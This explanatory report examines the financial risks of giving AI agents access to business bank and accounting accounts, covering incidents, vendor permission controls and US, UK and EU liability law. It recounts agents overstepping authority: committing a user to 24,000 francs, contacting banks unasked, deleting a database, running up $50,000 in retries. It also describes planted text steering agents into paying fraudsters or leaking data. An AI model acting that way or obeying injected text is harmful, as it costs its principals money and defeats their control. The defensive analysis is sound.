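An agent can also cost money without touching a bank account. A global financial services company gave an agent read and write access to its billing databases to reconcile anomalies in the ledger. When the agent encountered a corrupted empty value, its record-formatting tool failed. The agent retried more than 15,000 times in under an hour, which ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live transactions. Churchill (2026) retells the case in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, drawing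 on a report by Google Cloud and its security arm Mandiant, and identifies the missing limit as a spending ceiling that stops the agent. An alert or a monthly bill would have come too late to prevent the charges.

A small firm's agent is unlikely to make calls that cost more than $3 each, but the same kind of loop could use up a month's budget overnight. The worst-case loss therefore includes whatever the agent can charge to the firm's AI and cloud accounts. Prepaid credit without automatic top-up caps those charges.

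In a case closer to the design firm's size, an American entrepreneur asked an agent to find him a speaking opportunity at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated for him and committed him to paying 24,000 Swiss francs, which he had not authorised. The New York Times reported the case in March, according to *IA merge la cumpărături în locul nostru*, a Romanian television report on shopping agents by Știrile ProTV.

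The agent lacked an approval step before sending messages that accept an offer. A cap at the bank would not have prevented the incident, because the agent made a promise, not a payment. The simplest approval step is to let the agent draft emails but not send them. The owner would then have found the proposed acceptance in the morning, but the agent would have been much slower at negotiating, which was the job he had given it.

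### Agents inside US bank accounts

On 22 October 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article based largely on unnamed sources, that large US banks were finding outside agents at work in customers' accounts. In most cases the customer had willingly given the agent a username and password, although most banks require people to log in themselves.

According to Mills's sources, agents had contacted bank call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, Mills gave the example of an agent that complained to a bank without first consulting the account holder. But she also said that the agents were not hacking into or draining accounts, and were largely doing what their users had asked.

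The sources differ on how well banks can detect AI agents. One bank executive told Axios that the bank struggled to distinguish one agent from another, or an authorised agent from one that had got in by itself. A banking industry source told Reuters that banks typically spot and block transactions by agents that use customers' credentials, as Gulf News reported. Both could be right if banks recognise the well-known agents and miss others. Charles Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said his company blocks "tens and twenties" of attempts by major agents each week, according to IBTimes UK. That figure excludes any agents that Schwab mistook for customers.

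The banks' responses went beyond the login bans described earlier. Morgan Stanley began blocking outside agents, although a spokesperson said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. Bank of America restricted agents' access to consumer deposits while it worked out who would be liable for payments the agents authorise. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wants a person to authorise any money that leaves an account. Citi still lets customers share data through approved providers, on a read-only basis. Banks are also planning how to quickly secure customers' accounts or restore access to them after a serious incident.

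No report has established that a customer lost money. TechRadar's *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts* acknowledges this despite its alarming headline, and IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* describes the reports as evidence of a risk, not of widespread unauthorised transfers.

David Sacks, whom CBS News describes as the White House AI czar, objected to how Axios presented the story. He argued that an agent using a password its customer has shared may break the bank's terms but is not carrying out a cyberattack. He said banks should support agents that act for their customers. According to Blaze Media (2026), he called read-only access "a sensible interim step" but said full write access with the user's credentials was a different category of risk. He pointed to American Express as a model for the future, since its customers can grant, limit and revoke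 access for Muse, Meta's personal assistant.

Sacks and the banks are closer than the exchange suggests, since most banks already allow read-only access or are moving towards it. They differ mainly on whether customers should be able to grant more than read-only access. Sacks is right that consent separates these agents from intruders, but consent doesn't limit what an agent can do with a password. The agent that made the complaint presumably had its user's permission to log in.

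None of the agents in these cases was limited to a credential with less power than the customer's own, such as a read-only link through an aggregator. If the design firm shares its bank password instead of using such a link, the bank might also lock the account when it notices the agent. So far, lockouts look more common than losses of money, but one on payday could still delay staff pay.

### Why the cases do not give a rate

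These cases don't show how often agents cause losses, because they don't include how many firms give agents financial access or how many of those firms lose money. Some incidents are also more likely to become public than others. Pash and Crane published their own stories, and security companies choose which products to test and publish the attacks that work. Cryptocurrency cases are easy to find because anyone can see the transfers. A five-person firm whose agent paid a $450 bill twice would probably ask the supplier for a refund and not report the error.

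None of the incidents above involves an ordinary small business whose bookkeeping agent paid a fraudster. This is only weak evidence that such losses are rare, because the main products for small firms appeared in 2026 and most fraud goes unreported even when no AI is involved. The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre estimates that victims report only 5% to 10% of fraud, according to Head Topics' *Cybercrime shifts to con jobs as small businesses lose millions*. Reported losses from targeted email fraud, including fake supplier messages, came to $57.7 million in Canada in the first half of 2026. If that were only 5% to 10% of the money lost, actual losses would be between $577 million and $1.15 billion.

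In one of those frauds, criminals joined an email conversation between an eight-person electrical contractor in Ontario and its supplier, using an address with one extra letter, and asked for payment to a different account. The owner's wife, also his business partner, made five payments totalling $36,070 over nearly two months, until an email bounced back. No agent was involved. An agent might have detected the extra letter, or it might have made the same payments faster. In either case, a call to the phone number the company already had for the supplier would have exposed the fraud.

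Even the published details can be unreliable. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident database, lists significant data loss, but Railway later recovered the data. The Indian Express' *'No warning, no confirmation'* wrongly describes PocketOS as a car rental business. For Lobstar Wilde, OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) attributes the transfer to a misunderstood request, but Pash's account shows that the agent understood the request and misread its own balance. The difference affects the remedy, because clearer instructions could prevent a misunderstanding but would not have corrected the agent's reading of its balance.

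A firm may not be able to tell whether its agent caused a loss either. If the design firm sent $4,000 to a fraudster's account, the bank statement would look the same whether the invoice had fooled the agent or the owner. Only a log of the agent's tool calls could show which, and a firm without one would probably report the loss as ordinary supplier fraud.

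## Product documents: which permissions accounting and banking services offer

A small operator can set only the limits that its bank or accounting program provides. Most of the services compared here offer some form of read-only access, and those that move money usually require a person to release each payment. The services differ in who enforces the limits, and several have gaps that an owner would find only by reading the documentation closely. For example, QuickBooks has no read-only permission for the ledger, and Mercury, a US online business banking provider, lets an agent approve an expense claim, which is then paid with no further step.

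### Read-only access in QuickBooks and Xero

QuickBooks has no scope that would let the design firm's agent read its books without also being able to change them. Intuit's *Learn about scopes* lists a single scope for accounting data, which lets an app both read and update records, and another for processing customers' payments. An app that only draws charts of the firm's sales therefore receives a token that can also delete its invoices. Intuit does offer read-only scopes for some other data, including the definitions of custom fields and employees' pay types.

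The three switches described earlier in Intuit's local MCP server are a partial substitute. They hide tools whose names begin with `create_`, `update_` or `delete_`, but all three are off by default, according to Glama's copy of the server's settings. The server's only cautious default is that it connects to a test company until the owner changes the setting.

The switches don't change what the token permits, because its scope comes from the owner's consent at Intuit. With the switches on, a misled agent has no tool for deleting a customer, but a thief who has the contents of the settings file can still delete one from another program. If the token had a read-only scope, Intuit would refuse the deletion request.

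The switches also depend on developers naming tools consistently. According to the server's instructions, as Glama reproduces them, a tool outside the naming convention may appear or disappear unexpectedly. For example, a new tool called `void_invoice` might remain available even with all three switches on. An owner who relies on the switches therefore has to recheck the tool list after each update.

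Xero separates read access from write access in the ledger. StackOne, which builds connectors, lists pairs of Xero scopes such as `accounting.invoices` and `accounting.invoices.read`, with similar pairs for payments, contacts and bank transactions. For reports such as the balance sheet, it lists only a read version. According to Xero's *Granular Scopes*, an app that calls a function its scopes don't cover gets an error. The limit therefore also applies to anyone who steals the agent's token.

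The app's developer decides which of these scopes to request, and the owner can only accept or refuse. The owner may not be able to limit the app by connecting it through a read-only login either. In *Grant Read-Only API access please*, Daniel asked Xero for connections that can never write data. Another customer replied that read scopes now exist, but that someone with read-only access to Xero still can't connect an app that requests only read access. If that still holds, the person who connects the agent needs wider rights than the agent should have, and only the scope keeps the agent from using them.

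### How old permissions survive in Xero

Xero made its scopes this narrow only recently. According to its developer documentation, the old `accounting.transactions` scope gave an app read and write access to bank transactions, credit notes and invoices together. A customer complained in *Create more granular accounting scopes* that nobody could let an app create sales invoices without also giving it access to every bank transaction. Apps created since 2 March 2026 have to use the narrower scopes. Older apps have until September 2027 to switch, so one that the design firm connected in 2025 may keep its broad access until then.

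Signing in again doesn't necessarily narrow that access, because scopes in Xero are additive. Suppose the design firm approved an app in 2025 with `accounting.transactions`, and the developer now requests only `accounting.invoices.read`. The owner sees a new consent screen and agrees. Xero adds the new scope to the ones the owner granted before:

{accounting.transactions} + {accounting.invoices.read} = both scopes

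The old scope already lets the app read and write invoices, so adding the new read scope doesn't change what it can do. Although the owner has just agreed to a request for read access, the app can still alter invoices and bank transactions.

Xero recommends that developers first change the scopes their apps request, let customers get the new scopes as they reconnect, and prompt the rest to reconnect before the deadline. A developer can also force a customer to authorise the app again by removing the connection. An owner could disconnect and reconnect the app, but this helps only if the developer has already changed the request, because Xero lets a disconnected customer of an older app reconnect with the same broad scopes. The consent screen shows the owner which permissions the app is requesting.

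### Defaults for a new connection

The easiest way to connect an AI agent may give it full access even when a read-only option exists. PocketSmith's *MCP Server* describes two versions of the personal finance service's connector, a full-access one with 66 tools and a read-only one with 40. Neither can make payments. Users can get full access with one click in the Claude or ChatGPT directory. For read-only access in Claude, they have to open the settings, add a custom connector, name it, enter a web address and authorise it. Read-only access in ChatGPT also requires switching on developer mode.

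PocketSmith advises most people to choose full access. It says deleting anything always requires explicit approval, and users can ask the assistant to check before making other changes. The second safeguard is only an instruction, which the model may not follow. The read-only version is more reliable because its token permits only reading. But someone who wants a summary of last month's spending will probably take the one-click route, which comes with 26 tools they don't need.

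Brex, which provides company cards and expense software, has a read-only beta connector that stays off until an administrator enables it. Every employee can then connect an assistant with their own login. Employees can see their own expenses and cards and look up colleagues, but only administrators can ask about the whole company's spending. At the design firm, one decision by the owner would let five people connect five different assistants, each with its own rules for storing what it reads.

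An administrator can also connect to Brex with an API token, a long-lived key whose scopes they choose separately. This could create the same gap as in QuickBooks. The connector can't change anything, but if the token has wider scopes, anyone using it outside the connector would have them too. Brex recommends signing in through its consent page instead, or giving the token only the necessary scopes.

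### Payments that wait for a person

Mercury comes closest to draft-only access for supplier payments. If the design firm banked there and asked its agent to pay the $4,000 printing bill, the agent could create a payment request but not approve it. The owner would find the request under "Needs approval" in Mercury, check the recipient, amount and timing, and release the payment. Even if the firm's policy lets the owner pay without approval, Mercury still requires the person who made the request to confirm it. Mercury also states that a confirmation in chat does not count as approval.

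The agent can request payments only to recipients already in Mercury, and it has no tool for creating new ones. This blocks one version of the supplier fraud described earlier, in which planted text leads the agent to put a criminal's account on file. A fraudster could still persuade the owner to add the account by hand. An agent that loses its connection partway through a request may also ask for the same $4,000 twice. Mercury advises checking for an existing request after an uncertain result. If the agent does send a duplicate, the owner has to notice that two matching requests are waiting.

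Stripe, which processes payments and offers accounts that hold a business's money, applies approval rules according to the key the agent uses. Stripe's *API keys* explains that an administrator creating a key with restricted permissions can tag it for an autonomous agent by choosing "Authorizing agent access to your account" as its purpose. The tag turns on default approval rules, which Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* lists as covering refunds, cancelled subscriptions, payouts, currency conversions, and payments and transfers out of the account. If the agent attempts one of these, Stripe holds the action until a reviewer decides, and the request expires after 14 days. These defaults don't apply if the administrator chooses a different purpose or gives the agent an ordinary secret key.

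Stripe requires the reviewer to be someone other than the requester. It treats the agent's key as separate from the person who administers the account, so even a sole trader who is the account's only user can require approval for what the agent does.

Administrators can require approval only for refunds above a set amount. If the design firm sets that amount at $50 so that its agent can make small refunds alone, a misled agent could issue 100 refunds of $50 each, or $5,000 in total, without approval. Stripe also offers a condition based on the number of requests in a period. Only one active rule can apply to an action, so the firm would put both conditions in the same rule and require approval if a refund exceeds $50 or if the agent makes more than five requests in a day. The agent could then refund at most $250 a day without approval.

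Stripe's *Treasury for agents* describes tools that send money, transfer it between balances and set up new recipients. By default, the user has to approve any action that moves real money. Setting up a recipient moves no money, so an agent could add a fraudster's account without approval, and the owner might later pay it. Stripe gives the recipient tool its own permission, "Recipient Configuration: Write". The design firm could withhold that permission, enter recipients by hand and still let the agent propose payments.

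Whether a payment needs the owner's approval may also depend on how the owner connects the agent. Stripe's approval rules for outgoing payments work only with agent-tagged keys, whereas an owner who adds Stripe to Claude or ChatGPT signs in through a consent page. Stripe says its connector requires approval for moving money by default, but an owner who signs in this way should test that with a small payment before relying on it.

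Stripe also lets administrators restrict a tagged key to particular internet addresses, networks or countries. If a thief copies the key and uses it from elsewhere, Stripe blocks the request and notifies the business.

For Claude for Small Business, Anthropic promises that the owner approves the plan for the work first, which is a weaker safeguard than approving each payment. If the plan is to pay this week's bills, the owner may approve it before Claude has opened any invoices, when nobody knows the amounts or account numbers. That approval would prevent an unwanted task, but it would not prevent a payment of $45,000 for a $450 bill.

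The approval also takes place in Claude, so the token carries no such condition. Intuit similarly promises that every action through its QuickBooks connector will remain "reviewable and human-verified". In its example, the user reviews and sends an invoice without leaving the conversation. That kind of confirmation would not release a payment at Mercury.

### Actions that take effect at once

Mercury's approval step does not cover expense claims. An agent can approve them if its owner can, and its approval is final. Mercury pays approved claims in a batch at 1:49 p.m. Eastern time each weekday. The `reimbursements:manage` scope covers both submitting and approving claims, so an owner who can approve claims but only wants help filing taxi receipts also lets the agent approve everyone else's claims.

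An employee could submit a false claim for $900 with a note saying the owner has already approved it. If the agent relies on the note and approves the claim, the money could leave the account the same afternoon. A stranger who emails an invoice would find this route harder to use, because Mercury pays the person who submitted the claim, and that person needs a verified payout account. The main risks are a dishonest employee, a stolen employee login and an agent that misreads a receipt. In a firm with one administrator, the agent can also submit a claim in the owner's name and approve it, although the owner would receive the money.

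The firm can cap this loss by paying claims from a separate account with a small balance. A payout waits when the reimbursement account can't cover it, so an account with $500 in it could not pay the $900 claim. The cap would not hold if the firm refilled the account automatically or paid claims from the $60,000 operating account. An owner who spots a bad approval before the afternoon batch may also be able to stop the payment by marking the claim as paid outside Mercury, because Mercury doesn't pay claims marked that way.

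Budgets have a similar weakness. An agent can only draft a new budget, which a person must then publish. But it can raise the amount per person on a budget already in use, and the change takes effect immediately. Staff who spend against that budget could then spend more of the firm's money, even though the agent made no payment itself. Mercury prevents this for budgets linked to an agent's active card by letting the connector change only the budget's name and description.

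Changes the agent makes to the ledger in Books, Mercury's bookkeeping product, also appear in reports immediately. One tool can recategorise up to 100 transactions in a single call, and others can edit or delete journal entries. Mercury advises users to ask the agent to show its planned changes first, but this works only if the agent complies. Withholding a permission scope is more reliable. Creating, updating and deleting journal entries each require a separate scope, so the design firm could let the agent add entries but not delete them. The tools can't reconcile accounts or lock a finished month, so a person still has to do both.

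Mercury divides read access much less finely. A single `read` scope covers balances, statements, suppliers' account and routing numbers, and suppliers' tax forms. An owner who wants only a weekly cash balance has to give the agent access to all of this, unless the person who connects it has a Mercury login with fewer permissions. ChatGPT's bank link hides full account numbers. Mercury's *Security best practices* warns that requiring approval for payments does not protect against leaks, edits that take effect immediately, or approved reimbursements.

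### The services compared

| Service | Date of documents | Read-only choice | Draft-only payments | Limits per agent | Default | Who enforces the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intuit: hosted QuickBooks connector | 28 July and 26 August 2026 | None described | Lists no tool for paying suppliers | Permissions of the person who connects | Read and write | Intuit for permissions; review takes place in the chat |
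| Local QuickBooks server | Undated copies on Glama | Switches hide write tools | Records payments but sends none | Switches for each installation | All tools on, test company | Software on the owner's computer |
| Xero | Undated; describes changes from 2 March 2026 | Yes, through scopes | Not described | Scopes for each app | Developer chooses the scopes | Xero |
| Mercury | Undated | Yes | Yes, except reimbursements | Separate scopes for types of change | Old connections stay read-only | Mercury |
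| Brex | Undated | Only mode available | No payment tools | Own data, or more for administrators | Off until an administrator enables it | Brex |
| Stripe | Undated; sample code names a November 2026 version | Yes, through permissions | Yes | Permissions for each key; approval by amount or number of requests | Approval for money movement | Stripe |
| Anthropic: Claude for Small Business | 13 May 2026 | Depends on the connected service | Approval in Claude, which the owner can relax | Existing permissions in each service | Approval first | Claude for approvals; each service for permissions |
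| PocketSmith | Undated | Yes, by manual setup | No payment tools | Separate token for each mode | Full access with one click | PocketSmith |

The missing dates matter because these products change quickly. Mercury's and Brex's tools and some of Stripe's money-moving tools are still in beta or preview, and Brex warns that its tools may change. A connector that was read-only a few months ago may no longer be, so owners should check its current permissions before connecting it.

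These descriptions all come from the companies themselves and don't prove that the controls work. Anthropic added a warning to Claude for Excel, for example, but PromptArmor found that it didn't always appear. Documents from the same company can also contradict each other. Stripe says in *API keys* that its default approval rules cover changes to the account's configuration, but the list in *Set up two-party approvals* includes no such changes. Administrators can, however, add rules that require approval for changes to bank accounts and to the approval rules themselves.

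The documents also don't show which settings customers choose. Mercury's separate scopes give little protection to an owner who accepts every permission on the consent screen, and an administrator tired of interruptions can delete Stripe's default rules. PocketSmith's recommendation suggests that the company expects most users to have full access, but PocketSmith gives no figures.

### Permissions that grow after connection

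A connection can gain new powers after the owner approves it. On 28 July 2026, Intuit expanded its QuickBooks connector in Claude and its plugin in ChatGPT. Intuit's *QuickBooks Expands Connector in Claude and Plugin in ChatGPT* (2026) lists tools that create, send and delete invoices, set up recurring invoices, email payment links and add customers. The agent can also look up what the firm paid an employee last week. Intuit told customers who had already connected that the new features were available immediately, with "no extra setup required".

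Intuit's July announcement described the change as a move beyond read-only access, although the QuickBooks connector could already make some changes. PromptArmor's entry, added on 12 March, classed the connector as read and write. Intuit's *How to use the QuickBooks Connector in Claude* showed users how to import transactions into the general ledger and change the business's address. An owner who relied on the July announcement might wrongly conclude that the connector could not have changed the books before then.

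For the design firm, the most important addition would be the ability to send invoices. Suppose the owner connected Claude in April to get profit reports. Since July, an agent misled by planted text might be able to create a customer with an attacker's email address, write private figures into an invoice and send it to that address. The connection now has the outgoing channel that completes Willison's lethal trifecta, even if the owner never connected an email account.

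The evidence suggests, but doesn't prove, that Intuit didn't ask connected customers for new consent. Under Intuit's rules for outside developers, new invoicing tools wouldn't require it, because the accounting scope already covers invoices. Payroll is less clear, because Intuit lists a separate scope for pay types. However, Intuit runs this connector itself and may handle its permissions differently. The July announcement mentions no new consent step, and Intuit's *Connect QuickBooks Online to ChatGPT*, updated on 26 August, tells users only to find the plugin and sign in.

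An owner can check whether an old connection now reaches payroll by asking the agent "Who's on payroll?" Intuit suggests this question for testing whether the ChatGPT connection works. If the agent answers and the owner didn't expect it to see payroll, the connection has more access than the owner intended. This check will matter more as Intuit adds the tools it plans for running payroll and managing changes to pay.

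Mercury handled the same transition differently, by requiring customers with a read-only connection to authorise it again before the agent can change anything. The consent screen shows the write permissions. At Fintoc, a Latin American payment service, existing connections likewise keep the scopes that the customer originally approved.

Mercury asks for consent again only when a tool needs a scope that the connection lacks, which slows the growth of permissions but doesn't stop it. A new tool that used `reimbursements:manage` could become available to every agent that already has that scope, and a new reading tool could become available to every connection, since all reading tools share one scope. Narrow scopes limit how much access can be added this way. At QuickBooks, a single consent covers almost anything Intuit's accounting interface can do, including functions that developers haven't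 yet built into their apps.

QuickBooks now limits an app's connection to five years. Previously, regular use could keep it open indefinitely. According to Intuit's *Important changes to refresh token policy*, the limit applies to tokens issued under the accounting scope since October 2023, so the first will expire in October 2028. Intuit will show customers a notice 30 days before a connection expires and email them seven days before. Both will include a link to reconnect, so owners can easily renew access without reconsidering what the app can do.

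When an owner connects an agent to Stripe by signing in, the connection expires after 14 days, however often the agent uses it. The owner then has to authorise it again, which would bring up the permissions about 26 times a year. An agent-tagged key doesn't require this regular reauthorisation because Stripe intends it for persistent access. A firm that switches to a key to avoid signing in every two weeks gains the approval rules but loses the regular chance to review its agent's permissions.

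## Laws and contracts: who bears the loss

In the United States, a business usually bears the loss when its own agent sends money to the wrong place. Federal law limits consumers' losses from unauthorised transfers, but the limit doesn't apply to business accounts. Several large banks also now treat an agent's actions as the customer's own. In *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, Worldpay expects contracts, and eventually court decisions, to settle questions the law leaves open. For now, the best guide is how courts have treated people who misuse a login.

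### The consumer cap and the business rule

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, the federal rule that implements it, protect accounts that people hold mainly for personal, family or household purposes. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. In a dispute, the bank has to prove authorisation.

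A consumer whose password is stolen loses at most $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of finding out. The limit rises to $500 if they take longer but report within 60 days of the statement showing the first theft. After those 60 days, there is no limit on losses from further transfers until they report the problem. Wells Fargo sets out these limits in its online agreement and adds that they "do not apply to business accounts".

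If a thief took $3,500 from the design firm owner's personal account and the owner reported it the next day, the owner would lose $50. The same theft from the firm's operating account could cost the firm the full $3,500. A sole trader's business account has no cap on losses either, because the rule depends on what the account is for.

For businesses, the main rule is Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted. It covers wires and other payments that a customer tells its bank to send, and it allocates a loss in two steps:

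1. A payment is authorised if the customer approved it, or if the law of agency binds the customer to the act of someone it allowed to act for it. The customer bears the loss from an authorised payment.
2. The customer can also bear the loss from an unauthorised payment if it had agreed with the bank on a commercially reasonable security procedure. The bank must prove that it acted in good faith and followed both the procedure and any written instruction from the customer that restricts payments.

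A security procedure is an agreed way to check that a payment order came from the customer, such as a password plus a one-time code. A judge decides whether it was commercially reasonable, based on the customer's wishes and usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use. Even if the procedure was reasonable, the customer can recover the money by proving that the thief didn't get in through anyone the customer had entrusted with payments or through a source the customer controlled; whether the customer was careless doesn't matter.

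In two appeals court cases about stolen passwords, the outcome depended largely on the bank's security procedure. Thieves took about $589,000 from Patco, a family construction business in Maine. In 2012 the court found the bank's procedure unreasonable because the bank asked security questions on almost every payment, which made the answers easier for malware to capture, and did not act on warnings from its own risk-scoring system. Thieves also took $440,000 from Choice Escrow, a Missouri title company, which lost its case in 2014 because it had declined a setting that required a second person to approve each wire. An owner who declines such a setting so that an agent can pay bills unattended may also give up a legal claim against the bank.

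Written restrictions on payments can help the customer. If the design firm and its bank have agreed in writing on a $500 daily cap and the bank allows an unauthorised $4,000 payment, the bank will find it hard to make the firm bear the loss.

### Whether sharing a password removes the consumer cap

The consumer cap has an exception for people who hand over their credentials. Under Regulation E, if a consumer gives another person an "access device" (a card, code or password), that person's transfers do not count as unauthorised, even if they go beyond what the consumer allowed, until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them.

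The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, argues in its white paper *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) that this exception may apply to AI agents, leaving consumers liable for costly mistakes. The group's members would benefit from that reading, but the paper leaves open whether a consumer who connects an agent has "provided" an access device at all, and what happens if an attacker takes control of the agent.

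Lawyers disagree about the likely result. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's client alert, argues that the law presumes a transfer is authorised once the consumer has shared their credentials, even if the agent exceeds its instructions. Lande's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that agents could dramatically increase what banks owe under Regulation E.

Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. A court could treat the company that runs the agent as the person who received the password. It could also treat the agent as the consumer's tool and find that the consumer initiated the transfer. In either case the consumer would probably bear the loss. If the court instead found that no "person" had received the password, the exception would not apply.

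The exception also doesn't apply when someone obtains the access device through fraud or robbery. A criminal who collects passwords through a fake AI assistant therefore gains no authority from the customers who provide them. The answer is less clear when a customer gives the password to a genuine agent and a fraudster later misleads that agent, because the fraudster never receives the password.

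Regulators have not settled who bears the loss. In November 2026, a senator asked Rebekah Jurata, a nominee for assistant secretary of the Treasury, who should be responsible for a rogue agent's transfer. She declined to take a position, according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*. The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026) reported that officials privately think the law may need clarifying. In August, the National Consumer Law Center (2026), an advocacy group for low-income consumers, asked members of Congress to monitor agents closely and reject safe harbours for industry. It also told them that consumer protection law applies whether or not a company uses AI, but that general principle doesn't resolve whether a consumer who shares a password keeps the cap.

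### Bank terms on AI agents

Citi (2026) added a section on outside AI agents to its online agreement in November. The agreement covers sole proprietors and small businesses as well as consumers. If a customer gives an agent a login or otherwise lets it into an account, Citi treats the agent's actions "as authorized by You". It does the same if the login leaks from the agent to someone else. Citi also accepts no duty to investigate when an agent's action contradicts the customer's prompt.

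Other large banks have similar terms. From 24 November, Wells Fargo may treat requests from an outside AI tool "as if they came directly from you", according to its *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026). JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* make the customer responsible if an agent "performs unintended actions or exceeds the authority you gave it". From January 2027, the bank's updated Digital Services Agreement, which also covers online business banking, will treat a customer who gives an agent access as having authorised everything it does, according to National Law Review. PNC and Citizens have made similar changes to Citi's, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*.

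A customer may be unable to meet every term. JPMorgan Chase requires agents to identify themselves and label their traffic, which a small firm has no practical way to guarantee. PromptArmor's *How vendors deflect liability for AI risk* describes some of these conditions as very difficult or impossible to meet.

Older clauses in these agreements can also undo a firm's internal controls. Wells Fargo does not apply two-signature requirements to electronic transfers, so one login could send an amount that would need two signatures on a cheque. Citi has business customers confirm that everyone with online access has general authority to move the firm's money, and this confirmation overrides narrower limits in a banking resolution. If the design firm's agent used an assistant's login at Citi, the firm couldn't rely on an internal document limiting the assistant to small payments.

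The law limits how much of a loss these contracts can shift to customers. Consumers cannot waive their rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, and the official commentary on Regulation E bars banks from increasing a consumer's liability because of carelessness, such as writing a PIN on a card. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) notes that the banks' warnings do not automatically override federal law. For businesses, Article 4A generally prevents a bank from using a contract to shift more of the loss to the customer than the article allows. A court would have to decide whether a clause like Citi's merely records the authority the customer gave the agent, which is permissible, or rewrites the rule on unauthorised payments.

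### Three losses at the design firm

| What happened | Business account | Personal account |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has the bank password and pays the wrong amount | The firm bears the loss; close to settled | The consumer probably bears it; untested |
| The agent has a scoped token and obeys a planted instruction | The firm probably bears it; untested for software | Disputed and untested |
| A thief copies the token from the owner's laptop | The firm bears it if the security procedure was reasonable; the rule is settled, but its use for agents' tokens is untested | The cap probably applies; untested for tokens |

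In the first case, the owner gives the agent the bank password, and the agent misreads a $450 invoice and pays $45,000. The firm would bear the loss whether a court called the agent its representative or merely its software, because the firm let the agent make payments and the bank received a valid login. Citi notes that its security procedures verify who sent an instruction and are not meant to detect errors in it. Realistically, the firm has to hope that the supplier returns the extra $44,550.

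In the second case, the agent connects through a token that lets it pay bills, and planted text leads it to send $4,000 to a fraudster. This is most like a bookkeeper authorised to pay suppliers who falls for a fake invoice. The employer normally bears that loss, since the payment was authorised despite the deception. The firm could argue that it never authorised payments to strangers, and its argument is stronger if the token's scope or a written instruction to the bank excluded them. A restriction that exists only in the agent's prompt would help little, because the bank never saw it.

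For a personal account, Wells Fargo does not count a transfer as unauthorised if the customer initiated it, even if a fraudster tricked them into it. If the fraudster instead tricks the customer's AI agent into making the transfer, the customer has done nothing themselves. They could argue that the fraudster initiated the transfer, while the bank could reply that the customer's chosen agent did.

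If an owner personally approves the $4,000 payment, the bank has a stronger case because nobody can dispute that the customer authorised it. An approval step still makes sense because it can prevent the loss, but an owner who approves payments without reading them takes on the legal responsibility without getting that protection.

In the third case, a thief uses a stolen token to send $3,500. The firm didn't authorise this payment, so the outcome depends first on whether the bank's security procedure was commercially reasonable. A bank that accepts a token with no further check may find that hard to show, particularly if similar banks require a second confirmation. If the procedure was reasonable, the outcome depends on where the thief got the token. If it came from the settings file on the owner's laptop, which the firm controls, the firm would bear the loss even if it had not been careless.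 If it came from the servers of an AI company or aggregator, the firm could argue that it did not control the source. No court has ruled on that argument for AI agents.

Article 4A applies to banks. If the token belongs to a payment service that is not a bank, the service's contract may determine who bears the loss.

### Business credit cards and claims against the AI company

A credit card gives a small firm better protection against theft than its bank account does. Federal law limits liability for unauthorised use of a credit card, including a business card, to $50. An issuer can contract out of the limit only for organisations with ten or more employee cards, so the five-person design firm would keep it. Debit and prepaid business cards lack this statutory limit, although card networks often add their own protection.

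The $50 limit is less helpful when the firm's own agent makes the purchase. It does not apply if whoever used the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority", and Goodwin says this standard arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. The design firm would probably have to pay the full $480 for the unwanted software licence, rather than the $50 maximum that would probably apply if its card number were stolen.

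Suing the company behind the agent is rarely practical for sums like these. Participants at a 2025 Consumer Bankers Association symposium doubted that many consumers could bring small claims, since legal costs are high and most online services require arbitration. Business software contracts can be harsher. PromptArmor found that Splunk, a data analysis company, disclaims risks from its agents except in cases of gross negligence, defects or misconduct. Docker, which makes tools for running software, requires customers to cover its legal costs if its AI features cause harm.

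### The United Kingdom and the European Union

A five-person firm has much stronger rights in the United Kingdom. British payment law gives micro-enterprises the same core protection as consumers. A micro-enterprise is a business with fewer than ten staff and turnover or assets of no more than €2 million. Banks can contract out of many of these rules for larger businesses but not for micro-enterprises. In the European Union, each member state decides whether to treat micro-enterprises as consumers.

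A British or EU bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. After a theft, the customer may have to bear the first £35 in Britain or €50 in the EU. A customer who was grossly negligent or deliberately failed to keep credentials safe can lose the whole amount, so an owner who gives an agent the bank password takes a serious risk.

The law also requires an approval step for many payments. According to the law firm Freshfields (2026), payment providers must apply strong customer authentication when a user initiates an electronic payment. The user must give two independent proofs of identity, such as a registered phone and a fingerprint. For online payments, the confirmation must also be tied to the specific amount and payee, which is the kind of approval that works best against a misled agent. Small payments and payments to payees the customer has marked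 as trusted can be exempt. Worldpay points out that these rules can prevent an agent's payment from completing. If a bank skips a required check, the customer generally bears no loss unless they acted fraudulently.

European law also offers a safer alternative to sharing a password. A licensed payment initiation service can start payments from a customer's account with the customer's consent. If one of these payments is unauthorised, the bank refunds the customer first, so the customer doesn't have to work out which company failed. The bank then recovers the money from the service if the service was at fault.

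British and American law differ most on payments that a fraudster tricks someone into making. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse consumers and micro-enterprises up to £85,000 per claim for most such domestic payments, unless the customer was grossly negligent. If the design firm were in Leeds and its owner approved a bill after a fraudster had changed the supplier's account number, the firm could probably claim the money back. In the United States, it would have no such right. The British scheme was written for people who fall for scams, and it is untested whether it would also cover a payment made by a deceived agent while the owner was asleep.

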